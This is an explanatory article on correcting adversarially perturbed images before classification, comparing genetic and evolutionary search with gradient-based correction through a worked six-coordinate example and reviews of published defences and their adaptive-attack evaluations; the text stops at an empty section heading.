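# Genetic and evolutionary search for input corrections that undo adversarial perturbations, compared with gradient-based correction

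## Adversarial perturbations, input corrections and evolutionary search

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model misclassify it. The standard example is an image classifier, a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each possible class. In 2013, two research groups independently showed how to compute such changes for neural networks and other classifiers. The changes are often too small for a person to notice, and defending against them remains an open problem.

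Most defences against adversarial perturbations change how the network is trained. A smaller group leaves the network unchanged and applies an input correction, a further change to the received image that is meant to undo the attacker's damage and restore the right label. Most published systems search for this correction by following the network's gradients, but a few use evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate corrections, scores them, and makes new ones from the best. Genetic algorithms are the best-known version. The case for evolving corrections depends on how much accuracy they restore for the computation they use, and on whether any of that accuracy remains when attackers know about the defence.

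### The attacker's problem

Write x for a clean image, y for its true label, and fₖ(x) for the score that the classifier f gives to class k. The classifier alone, without any correction, is the static model. The attacker adds a perturbation δ. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, count the attack as a success if

argmaxₖ fₖ(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every pixel value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

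In words, the class with the highest score is no longer the true one, the change stays within the perturbation budget ε, and the result is still a valid image. Researchers usually measure δ by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

A label flips all at once and gives no hint of progress before it does, so attackers usually work with a loss L, a number that grows as the network's confidence in the right class falls:

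maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked this problem with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L)).

The gradient ∇L gives, for every pixel value at once, the direction that raises the loss. PGD moves each value by a small amount α in that direction, and Π projects the image back into the budget if it is outside. Each step takes one forward pass (an evaluation of the network) and one backward pass (a computation of its gradient). Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, they were attacking static models. If a defender puts a search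 procedure in front of the network, the attacker may have no usable gradient.

The usual measure of a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under attack. Any measured figure is an upper bound. If an attack fools the model on 40 of 100 images, robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack might fool it on some of the other 60. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look more robust than it is, which is the main risk in reading this literature.

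### What the attacker may know

An attacker who has the network's weights can compute gradients and run PGD. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this the white-box setting in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Black-box attackers can only send in inputs and read the outputs. Some see a score for each class and can estimate a gradient from how the scores change between queries. Others see only the winning label and have to search along the boundary where it changes. Even so, NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also compute a perturbation on a different model and try it on the target, which is called a transfer attack.

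An attacker may know every weight of the static model without knowing that the defender corrects inputs before classifying them. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. NIST treats adaptive attacks as part of the white-box setting. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, classify them separately, arguing that white-box attacks can be generic, while an adaptive attack is tailored to one target.

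Alfarra and colleagues also argue that worst-case results may matter little in practice, since many commercial services expose only predictions. Croce and colleagues instead assume that the attacker knows everything except the state of the random number generator, including the weights, any auxiliary networks and the test-time procedure. Past results favour this stricter test for anything offered as a security measure. NIST cites one study that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial inputs and another that circumvented 13 published defences. Alfarra and colleagues are right, though, that black-box results can help choose between two defences that perform equally well in the worst case.

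### The defender's problem

The defender receives x′ = x + δ and knows neither x nor δ. The task is to find a correction d such that

argmaxₖ fₖ(x′ + d) = y, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε_d,

where ε_d is the defender's own budget. (Without a bound, the "correction" could replace the picture with a different one.) A solution nearly always exists. If ε_d is at least as large as ε, then d = −δ restores the clean image, and a good static model classifies most clean images correctly.

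The defender cannot recognise a successful correction when it finds one. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* that the defender cannot simply minimise the L that the attacker maximised, because L depends on the true label y, which the defender doesn't know and needs the classifier to predict.

The network's confidence is also a poor guide. On an ordinary network, attackers can often move an image to any class they choose with a small perturbation, and a correction can do the same. If the attacked image is a picture of a cat, there is a d within the defender's budget that yields "cat", another that yields "dog", and quite possibly one that yields "truck", each with high confidence.

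So the defender must optimise something else, a quantity that is computable without the label and that, with luck, improves when the right label comes back. This is a proxy objective. Writing it as J, the problem that a defender can actually solve is

minimise J(x′ + d) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε_d.

Mao and colleagues use a contrastive loss from self-supervised learning as J. They train an auxiliary network on clean images to produce similar internal features for crops and recoloured versions of the same picture, and dissimilar features for versions of different pictures. The loss measures how badly an image violates this pattern, and it requires no label. When they attacked the classifier, this loss also rose, although the attack had not targeted it. They correct the attacked image by modifying it to bring the loss back down.

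Alfarra and colleagues use the classifier's own predicted label as a simpler proxy for y, and look for the change that makes the network more confident in that prediction. Images that the static model classifies correctly stay correct, so the method loses almost no accuracy on clean inputs. But if an attacker has already pushed x′ into the "dog" class, the correction pushes it further into that class. Any benefit therefore has to come from making the attacker's search harder. Alfarra and colleagues argue theoretically that, under certain assumptions, a simple black-box attack needs more queries against the corrected classifier than against the static one.

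A proxy can also fail because the attacker knows about it. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reverse an attack if x′ already has as low a contrastive loss as a clean image. They expect that using part of the perturbation budget to keep that loss low will weaken the attack on the classifier.

None of this depends on how the defender searches. Whether the defender minimises J with a genetic algorithm or a gradient method, a low J does not guarantee the correct label. A stronger optimiser does not fix this, and may more reliably find inputs with a low J and the wrong label.

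### The evolutionary loop

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, describe the general form of evolutionary search. A genetic algorithm applies this form to input corrections as follows.

1. Initial population. Create N candidate corrections, for instance N random perturbations within the budget ε_d. A candidate can also be a list of image operations, such as "blur slightly, then reduce the number of colours".
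2. Fitness. Apply each candidate to x′ and compute its score by the fitness function, here the proxy objective. If the proxy uses the network, this takes at least one forward pass per candidate.
3. Selection. Choose parents, giving better-scoring candidates a better chance.
4. Crossover. Combine parents into offspring, for example by taking the upper half of the perturbation from one and the lower half from the other. With lists of operations, the offspring can take the beginning of one list and the end of another.
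5. Mutation. Change a few entries of each offspring at random, and clip the result if it exceeds the budget.
6. Replacement. Score the offspring, then keep the N best out of parents and offspring together as the next generation.
7. Stopping rule. Repeat from step 3 until a fixed number of generations has passed, or the best fitness has stopped improving. Apply the best candidate to x′ and classify the result.

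An evolution strategy such as CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws each new candidate from a normal distribution with mean m, step size σ and covariance matrix C, in the notation of *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016). Instead of using crossover, it moves m to a weighted average of the selected candidates (*Assessing Ranking and Effectiveness of Evolutionary Algorithm Hyperparameters Using Global Sensitivity Analysis*, 2022). Clonal selection, modelled on how immune cells improve their fit to a pathogen, copies the best candidates and mutates the copies, usually without recombination.

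The genetic algorithm doesn't use gradients, so its fitness function can be anything that returns a number. Candidates may be discrete, such as a choice and order of image operations, or may pass through non-differentiable software. The drawback is that each evaluation yields only one number. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and one backward pass gives a direction for all of them, whereas the genetic algorithm must estimate useful directions from which candidates score well. With 50 candidates and 40 generations, it makes about 2,000 evaluations for one image.

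Dong and colleagues recommend evolutionary search for problems where the searcher has only black-box access. Many attackers are in that position, but defenders normally own the model and can compute its gradients. For input corrections, the better argument for evolution is therefore that it can search discrete or non-differentiable spaces. That argument is weak when the correction is an ordinary pixel-by-pixel perturbation.

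### Searching at test time and searching in advance

A defender can run this loop separately for each incoming image. The correction is then tailored to that image and attack, but the true label is unavailable and every classification requires a full search.

Alternatively, the defender can search once, before deployment, for a single transformation to apply to all inputs. The defender can attack a set of labelled images and use robust accuracy on that set as the fitness function, so the search needs no proxy. After the search, the only computation per image is applying the transformation. However, the transformation is fixed, so an attacker can study it, and it has to work against attacks that were absent from the search. The genetic algorithm in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (2019) runs a similar search for the opposite purpose.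 It evolves short sequences of image transformations, scored over a dataset, to find those under which a model fails. The number of evaluations grows with population size times number of steps, and scoring the candidates takes most of the computation.

Evolution during training, where the algorithm selects training examples, network architectures or loss functions, produces a different static model and lies outside this subject.

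### A small literature

Few studies evolve corrections at test time. The 2026 survey by Dong and colleagues covers evolutionary attacks, defences and self-modifying systems, but lists only two systems under inference-time defence. RAILS evolves a population of labelled examples around each test input, and an artificial immune system for face recognition evolves strategies for removing adversarial noise. Only the face-recognition system searches for an input correction in the strict sense, since RAILS leaves the input as it is and changes what the defender compares it with. The survey covers only representative work, and a few other systems exist. Still, it lists at least six evolutionary attacks on image classifiers. On the gradient side, Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine test-time defences as early as 2022, none of them evolutionary.

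Fair comparison matters more than usual with so few systems, and Dong and colleagues find it lacking. They write that existing benchmarks often assess robustness and search efficiency separately, so readers cannot tell whether similar gains took similar effort. They call for a benchmark that measures both "under the same evaluation budget", either by fixing the budget and comparing the results or by fixing a target and comparing the budget needed to reach it. Because evolutionary search is random, they also want results from several independent runs. They criticize attack studies, in terms that apply equally to corrections, for often varying the representation of candidates, the fitness function and the query budget all at once, which makes it hard to tell what the evolutionary part contributed.

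Comparing genetic and gradient-based input corrections on an equal budget would mean counting forward and backward passes per image, with both methods minimising the same proxy objective under the same ε_d. RobustBench, the best-known public ranking, does not provide this comparison. Dong and colleagues list it among the standard resources for robust accuracy, but according to Croce and colleagues in 2022, it excluded models that optimise during inference, which rules out both kinds of test-time correction.

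## A worked example: correcting one perturbed input by genetic search

The following example is invented, with numbers small enough to check by hand. An input has six coordinates between 0 and 1, like an image of six pixels. The static model computes the score

s = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄

and returns class A if s is positive and class B if s is negative. It ignores x₅ and x₆. The clean input is (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 1, 1). Its true class is A, and its score is 0.4.

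The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.15. Lowering x₁ and x₃ and raising x₂ and x₄ by the full amount gives (0.45, 0.55, 0.45, 0.55, 1, 1). Each of the four changes lowers the score by 0.15, so the score falls from 0.4 to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the static model outputs B.

### Candidates and crossover

Suppose the defender can add −0.15, 0 or +0.15 to each coordinate, with the result clipped to between 0 and 1. This gives 3⁶ = 729 candidate corrections, each written as a list of signs. The correction (+, −, +, −, 0, 0) undoes the attack exactly.

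Many other candidates also work. A correction restores class A whenever its helpful changes to the first four coordinates outnumber its harmful ones by at least two, and 135 of the 729 candidates meet this condition. A random initial population of 20 would contain about four of them, so a successful correction is easy to find here.

Take two candidates that each repair half of the damage, (+, −, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, +, −, 0, 0). Each raises the score by 0.3, from −0.2 to 0.1. Crossover after the second coordinate gives the child (+, −, +, −, 0, 0), with a score of 0.4. (The opposite combination is all zeros and leaves the score at −0.2.)

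Mutation alone would also reach the child, but more slowly. If each mutation gives one random coordinate a new random value, and the search rejects any change that lowers the score, going from either parent to the child takes 18 attempts on average. Crossover helps because the coordinates contribute to the score independently, so the child can combine the gains of both parents. *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (2014) proves a similar result for OneMax, a test problem in which fitness is the number of ones in a string of bits. On OneMax, a broad class of genetic algorithms with crossover is at least twice as fast as any evolutionary algorithm using only standard mutation, up to small-order terms. The advantage may not carry over to deep networks, where pixels interact in their effect on the score.

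### Three fitness functions

The correction the search selects depends on how it ranks its candidates. The defender could rank them by highest true-label score, highest confidence or smallest distance. The table gives all three measures for five of the candidates.

| Correction | True-label score s | Confidence \|s\| | Squared distance to exemplar A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
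| (+, −, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.085 |
| (0, 0, +, −, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.085 |
| (+, −, +, −, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| (−, +, −, +, 0, 0) | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.49 |

The true-label score works as a fitness function here. Both parents score higher than the uncorrected input, their child scores higher than either parent, and no candidate scores above 0.4. But the defender does not know the true class, and if it were B, the right fitness function would be −s.

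Confidence can be computed without a label, but it fails as a fitness function here. The highest value, 0.8, belongs to (−, +, −, +, 0, 0), which repeats the attack and moves the image deeper into class B. The search is also unlikely to find the right correction along the way, because both parents have lower confidence than doing nothing, so selection would tend to discard them. When the score is linear and the correction can push equally far in both directions, |s| is always largest on the side where the attacker left the image.

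Many test-time methods use the entropy of the prediction instead of |s|. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. If the model computes the probability of class A as 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the entropy depends only on |s| and falls as |s| grows, so minimising entropy is the same as maximising |s|. The anti-adversary defence of Alfarra and colleagues optimises confidence, and Croce and colleagues point out that it inherits the static model's decision boundary.

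*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) observes that models often misclassify adversarial inputs with high confidence. Its defence therefore first raises entropy to move the image back towards the decision boundary, then lowers it. In the six-coordinate example, raising entropy would bring s from −0.2 to about 0, where lowering it again favours neither continuing towards A nor returning to B. If the method works on a real network, the two sides of the boundary must differ in some way that a linear score does not capture.

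The third fitness function uses clean reference images, or exemplars. The defender stores one for each class:

- A: (0.65, 0.35, 0.65, 0.35, 1, 1)
- B: (0.35, 0.65, 0.35, 0.65, 0, 0)

The defender finds the exemplar nearest to the received image and uses the squared distance to it as the fitness function, where smaller is better. Before correction, the squared distance is 4 × 0.2² = 0.16 to A and 4 × 0.1² + 1 + 1 = 2.04 to B, so the defender uses A as the target. The best candidate, (+, −, +, −, 0, 0), reduces the squared distance to 0.01 and restores class A.

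This success comes from x₅ and x₆. On the first four coordinates alone, the received image is closer to B, at 0.04 against 0.16. The exemplars contain information that the classifier does not use and the attacker did not change, whereas confidence adds no information beyond the misled classifier's output.

The nearest exemplar's label already provides a classification, so the search that follows only changes the image until the static model outputs the same label. A defender who trusts the exemplars could skip the correction and use that label directly, which is closer to what *RAILS* (2020) does with evolved examples. Correcting the image makes more sense if the proxy can be used to judge whether an image looks clean but not which class it belongs to.

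### The same objectives with a gradient

A defender with gradients can take one signed step of 0.15 on each objective:

- The gradient of s is (1, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0). Following it gives (+, −, +, −, 0, 0) and a score of 0.4.
- At s = −0.2, the gradient of |s| is (−1, 1, −1, 1, 0, 0). Following it gives (−, +, −, +, 0, 0) and a score of −0.8.
- The gradient of the squared distance to exemplar A is (−0.4, 0.4, −0.4, 0.4, 0, 0). Going against it gives (+, −, +, −, 0, 0) and a score of 0.4.

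In each case the gradient step reaches a best candidate among the 729. Genetic search would reach the same result with more computation, so whether the correction works depends on the objective rather than the optimiser. A population of 20 over 10 generations takes about 200 evaluations, while the gradient step takes one forward and one backward pass.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, give a more general reason to expect this. They prove that evolving a network's weights by accepting or rejecting random mutations is equivalent, in the limit of small mutations, to gradient descent on the same loss with added noise. Their result is for weights rather than inputs, and it doesn't cover crossover or large mutations. If an objective has several optima, a genetic algorithm and a gradient method can still end up at different ones.

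### Objective against optimiser in real networks

A linear score in six coordinates is a very easy case. The best test on a real network comes from test-time adaptation, a neighbouring field that adjusts models to noisy or blurred images without labels. In *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024) kept an image classifier's weights fixed and optimised a few extra input vectors, called prompts, that the network receives along with the image. They tested both stochastic gradient descent and the evolution strategy CMA-ES on two objectives. One was entropy alone, and the other added the discrepancy between the network's internal activations on the test images and on a small set of clean ones. The two objectives differ in much the same way as confidence and exemplar distance. The table shows average accuracy over 15 types of image corruption.

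| Optimiser | Entropy | Entropy plus activation discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 50.7% | 64.6% |
| CMA-ES | 44.9% | 65.4% |

Without adaptation, accuracy was 55.5%. Both optimisers lowered accuracy when they minimised entropy alone and raised it with the better objective. Switching from entropy alone to the better objective raised accuracy by 13.9 points with gradient descent and 20.5 points with CMA-ES. Switching optimisers changed accuracy by 5.8 points on entropy alone and 0.8 points on the better objective.

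In the same experiments, the objective mattered more than the optimiser only when the optimiser could make progress on it. When Niu and colleagues optimised the network's normalisation parameters instead of prompts, gradient descent on the better objective reached 70.5%, but CMA-ES fell to 0.1%. They attribute this to the much larger number of parameters. Plain evolutionary search may well be unable to correct a large photograph pixel by pixel. Correcting single images would also be harder for evolutionary search than optimising the prompts was, because CMA-ES carried its progress on the prompts over from one batch of test images to the next.

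Later work has largely kept the objective and replaced the optimiser. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the activation discrepancy is now common in methods that use only forward passes, but several of them have replaced CMA-ES with ways of estimating a gradient that need less computation. The prompt method of Niu and colleagues used 28 forward passes per image in its most accurate setting. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *EVA-0* higher accuracy with two passes and a 14-fold speed-up.

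A low value of a poor objective is weak evidence of high accuracy. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one entropy-based method five times on blurred images, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was always between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy.

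None of these experiments involved an attacker, but Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) compared correction objectives on attacked images in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*. They used CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to text descriptions. All the corrections used gradients and a budget of 4/255. Average robust accuracy over 16 datasets was 2.7% without correction, 12.0% when the correction raised confidence in the predicted label, and 13.8% when it raised the loss for all classes at once. It reached 39.2% with their proposed objective, which moves the network's internal representation of the image as far as possible from where it started.

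The number of steps does not explain the difference, since the 13.8% result used 20 gradient steps per image and the 39.2% result used two. However, Xing and colleagues adapted the two rival methods to CLIP themselves, and their own method has extra components, including a test that stops the correction on images that look clean. The attacker in this comparison knew the model's weights but not that a correction would follow. The results support the claim that objectives differ greatly in how well they undo an existing attack, but they don't show how well any of them would work against an adaptive attack.

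### A stronger attacker

In the six-coordinate example, a full attack with budget ε on the first four coordinates lowers the score to 0.4 − 4ε. The score is zero, a tie, at ε = 0.10, and the static model fails at any larger budget. A successful correction of 0.15 per coordinate adds 0.6 to the score. The corrected score is 1.0 − 4ε, so the defence works up to a budget of 0.25.

Larger corrections of 0.25 per coordinate raise the limit further, to 0.35, but the search gets harder near that limit. At a budget of 0.34, only 9 of the 729 candidates restore class A, compared with 135 in the original example. A genetic algorithm would probably need more evaluations to find one, while the gradient method still needs a single step.

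No correction, however large, holds beyond 0.35, because the attacker can then make the wrong exemplar the nearer one. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, give a formula for the smallest attack that does this. For a clean input x and exemplars a and b, where a has the right class, it is

ε = (‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖₁).

The numerator is the difference between the two squared distances. The last term, ‖a − b‖₁, is the sum of the absolute differences between the exemplars over all coordinates. Here the formula gives (2.25 − 0.01) / (2 × 3.2) = 0.35. At that budget, the attacked image is (0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.65, 0.65), and its squared distance to each exemplar is 0.885. At larger budgets, the search minimises the distance to B.

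This attack has to change x₅ and x₆. The static model does not use them, so its gradient there is zero and PGD on that model would never change them. Suppose the defender may move each coordinate by up to 0.4, and the attacker has a budget of 0.45. A transfer attack computed on the static model changes only the first four coordinates. Exemplar A is still the nearer one, the correction brings the score back to 0.2, and the defence appears to hold. An adaptive attacker uses the same budget on all six coordinates, and the defence fails.

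*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) studies a similar contest, in which both sides add a perturbation to the input of a classifier with a locally linear boundary. Assuming full knowledge of how the data are generated, it finds an equilibrium between a one-step gradient attack and a defence that adds random noise. The exemplar correction, by contrast, is a fixed rule, so an attacker who knows the exemplars can work out in advance how it will correct any image.

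One unusual merit of the exemplar rule, which *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) stresses, is that the distance to a nearest-exemplar boundary follows from a formula, so it is a guarantee rather than an estimate. In the example, no attack smaller than 0.35 can change the nearest exemplar. Real photographs are harder to compare than the example's six coordinates, however. Voráček and Hein found that exemplars compared pixel by pixel were not competitive even on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, so they used a distance computed from a neural network's internal features. A defender who does the same gets a more useful proxy but also gives the attacker a second network to target.

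## Genetic search for sequences of image-processing operations

Genetic search makes most sense for discrete candidates like sequences of image operations, such as blurring or thinning. Gupta, Akhtar and Dasgupta (2020) built a defence on such a search in *Determining Sequence of Image Processing Technique (IPT) to Detect Adversarial Attacks*. Their system detects perturbed images but does not restore the right label.

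### Encoding and fitness

The detector relies on the operations changing attacked and clean images by different amounts. Smoothing, for instance, may alter an attacked image more because it removes some of the attacker's noise. The detector subtracts the processed image from the received one and measures the difference, mainly through its histogram (the number of pixels at each brightness). Gupta and colleagues argue that this removes the picture's content and leaves only the effect of the processing.

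Each candidate is a string of bits. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, each pair of bits encodes one operation: 00 does nothing, 01 and 10 are two kinds of edge-preserving smoothing, and 11 adds noise. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, each operation uses three bits, which adds thinning, pixelation, blurring and sharpening to the options. Some sequences also begin with a conversion to greyscale, which is fixed before the search.

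To score a candidate, the algorithm applies the sequence to a set of attacked images and a set of clean ones. If Hₐ and H_c are the average histogram values of the resulting difference images, one part of the fitness is

(Hₐ − H_c)².

The other parts are the Euclidean distance between the two histograms, their cross-entropy, the cross-entropy of normal curves fitted to them, and a loss for telling the two sets apart. A weighted sum combines all five. The defender knows which images in the search set are attacked, so the search needs no proxy objective. The search also never runs the classifier.

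The population has about 30 sequences, initially chosen with some human judgement about which operations might help. In each generation, the algorithm keeps the better half and replaces the rest by two-point crossover, in which a child takes the middle of its string from one parent and both ends from the other. Mutation flips a bit with probability 0.05. In one MNIST run against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single gradient step, the best fitness rose from 61.65 to 89.46 in 20 generations. The best string, 111100, encodes adding noise twice, followed by no operation.

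The search runs before deployment, separately for each attack and dataset. Gupta and colleagues keep two or three good sequences per attack and combine them into sets that cover all the attacks. At test time, the system picks one of these sets at random for each incoming image. If the measurements fall in the range typical of attacked images, the system records the image in a security monitoring tool. Otherwise it passes the unprocessed image to the classifier.

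### What a correction would require

To turn this detector into an input correction, the defender would have to give the classifier the processed image. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) does this with fixed transformations such as JPEG compression. The fitness function would also have to reward restored labels, for instance by using robust accuracy on the search set minus the errors that processing causes on clean images. Scoring a candidate would then take one forward pass per image.

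This search would probably favour different sequences, because the present fitness function rewards operations that exaggerate the difference between attacked and clean images. Several of the winning sequences sharpen the image twice or add noise repeatedly, and either could easily make classification worse. A defender with several sequences would also need a rule for combining their results into a single label, whereas a detector can raise an alarm when any one sequence indicates an attack.

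### Detection rates

Gupta and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that were attacked with the share of attacked images that were flagged. For each attack, they tested on equal numbers of attacked and clean images, so a detector that flagged every image would score 0.67.

The table compares sequences evolved for each attack with a sequence evolved only on FGSM. That sequence scored 0.98 on MNIST and 0.97 on CIFAR-10 against FGSM. JSMA changes a few influential pixels, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool search for very small perturbations, and HopSkipJump uses only the model's output labels.

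| Attack | MNIST, own sequence | MNIST, FGSM sequence | CIFAR-10, own sequence | CIFAR-10, FGSM sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| JSMA | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| DeepFool | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.97 | 0.70 | not tested | not tested |

Scores on ImageNet were lower, at 0.86 for FGSM and 0.79 for JSMA. On CIFAR-10, the score fell to 0.75 under a black-box local search attack.

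The FGSM sequence works against PGD, which also follows the sign of the gradient, but is worse than flagging everything against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. The high scores therefore depend on including a similar attack in the search. Random sets of sequences reduce this problem and reached an F1 score of 0.93 on a mixture of all the attacks. But adding sequences also adds false alarms. Using six sequences instead of three raised accuracy from 90% to 98% but lowered the F1 score to 0.90.

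The sequence evolved for FGSM detected PGD slightly better than the sequences evolved for PGD. Either the genetic algorithm missed better sequences, or its fitness function correlates only weakly with detection performance. However, the test sets were small. Gupta and colleagues generated at least 250 images per attack and used three quarters of them in the search. They also discarded attacked images that no longer fooled the classifier once saved as ordinary image files, and most of these came from the more advanced attacks.

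### The adaptive test

Gupta and colleagues tested the defence against an adaptive attack by using BPDA on one fixed sequence of blurring, smoothing and pixelation. BPDA replaces operations that lack a usable gradient with differentiable approximations. The F1 score for PGD fell only from 0.93 to 0.91 on MNIST and from 0.91 to 0.89 on CIFAR-10.

This attack did not target the full defence. BPDA is normally used to find an image that the classifier mislabels after processing, but here the classifier receives the original image and only the detector uses the processed one. An attacker who knew this would try to fool the classifier on the original image while keeping the detector's measurements in the clean range. Gupta and colleagues describe no attack that tried to control those measurements, so the small drop is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against one.

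The test also left out the random choice of sequences. Gupta and colleagues argue that with 40 sequences a defender could form more than 50,000 sets, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the right one. But an attacker who finds a perturbation that looks clean under all 40 sequences doesn't have to guess, because it gets past every set.

BPDA can be a weak attack even when it has the right target. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) re-evaluated an earlier defence that applies a random series of image operations and classifies the result. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the defence's robust accuracy was 52.3% under BPDA. It fell to 25.2% when the attack used exact gradients wherever they existed and BPDA only for the remaining operations.

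### Whether the search needed a genetic algorithm

Gupta and colleagues justify the genetic algorithm by the number of possible sequences. For four operations and a maximum length of eight, they give 24,684,612. The correct number is

4 + 4² + 4³ + … + 4⁸ = 87,380.

Their total equals 1⁸ + 2⁸ + … + 8⁸, which swaps the base and the exponent and is about 280 times too high.

The searches they report were smaller still. All the MNIST solutions are six bits long, which allows 64 strings. Since one of the four operations does nothing, these strings describe only 40 different sequences. A genetic algorithm that replaces half of a population of 30 in each generation makes about 330 evaluations in 20 generations, enough to score every string five times. The CIFAR-10 solutions are about 12 bits long, and 12 bits allow 4,096 strings. Scoring all of them would be practical, since each evaluation only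 runs simple filters on a few hundred images.

An exhaustive search would also find the fittest sequence every time. After 100 generations, the genetic algorithm returned the listed sequence in 30% to 80% of runs on MNIST and 20% to 50% on CIFAR-10. Gupta and colleagues consider this variation useful because it gives the defender more sequences to choose from at random. A defender could get the same variety by ranking all the sequences and keeping the best few dozen.

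The first author's dissertation, *Robust filtering schemes for machine learning systems to defend Adversarial Attacks* (Gupta, 2021), describes a larger version of the system. It uses 17 operations without repeats, and its fitness function also rewards speed and a mixture of different kinds of operation. There are about 10¹⁵ ordered sequences, but each operation flags images independently, so the order affects running time but not accuracy. Only 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations therefore need to be compared for accuracy. A defender could run each operation once on every image, record which images it flags, and score every combination from those records.

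Gupta counted how many candidates each search method examined before finding sequences with over 85% accuracy. The genetic algorithm needed fewer candidates than random search, although Gupta concedes that random search may be suitable when there are few operations. Gupta also reports being unable to complete a brute-force search with ten operations, which is puzzling because the dissertation's formula gives only 1,024 combinations in that case.

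Two other results in the dissertation weaken the case for the evolved sequences. A random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, reached 99% accuracy on the same image measurements, against 98% for the genetic method. Gupta prefers the genetic method partly because a random forest, as a learned model, can itself be attacked. The evolved sequences also overfitted. When the search optimised accuracy alone, the F1 score on CIFAR-10 fell from 90% during the search to 72% in testing. When the search also rewarded diversity, the score fell less, from 88% to 83%.

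### Genetic against random search

Volpi and Murino (2019) made a more informative comparison in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, though they were looking for transformations that make a model fail. Their candidates are sequences of three or five operations, such as changing the contrast or strengthening the red channel, and most operations have 20 or 30 possible strengths. This gives roughly seven to nine million sequences of three operations and more than 200 billion sequences of five.

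The fitness of a sequence is the model's accuracy on a set of labelled images processed with that sequence, and lower is better. The genetic algorithm keeps a population of ten, favours parents that cause low accuracy, and after crossover replaces each operation with probability 0.1. Random search draws sequences uniformly and keeps the one that causes the lowest accuracy. The table shows the lowest accuracy each method found, with the number of evaluations in brackets. The genetic results are the best of three or six runs, and their evaluation counts include all of those runs.

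| Task | Operations | No transformation | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 99.3% | 16.0% (10,000) | 12.2% (6,000) |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 94.6% | 72.4% (1,000) | 56.5% (3,030) |
| Labelling street scenes | 5 | 86.2% | 45.8% (500) | 31.1% (1,530) |
| Face detection | 3 | 87.8% | 78.9% (15,000) | 70.5% (6,060) |
| Face detection | 5 | 87.8% | 51.6% (15,000) | 17.4% (6,060) |

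On CIFAR-10 and the street scenes, the genetic algorithm had about three times as many evaluations, which may explain some of its advantage. On MNIST and face detection, it did better with fewer evaluations. Its lead in face detection grew from 8 points with three operations to 34 points with five, which fits the idea that evolution helps most in spaces too large to sample well. However, the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13 points for the longer face-detection sequences.

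Volpi and Murino also used random and genetic search during training, adding the most harmful sequences to the training data as they found them. Here the two methods used similar numbers of evaluations per search, 100 for random and 110 for genetic. The resulting digit classifiers differed by at most 1.5 points on four unfamiliar digit datasets. This compares the searches only indirectly, through the trained models, but it suggests that genetic search adds little over random search when evaluations are few.

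Volpi and Murino did not search for sequences that restore accuracy on attacked images, but their results suggest that a genetic algorithm would be worth using for this if the sequences were long and each operation had many settings. The original search by Gupta and colleagues used short sequences and operations with few settings.

### Later searches over transformations

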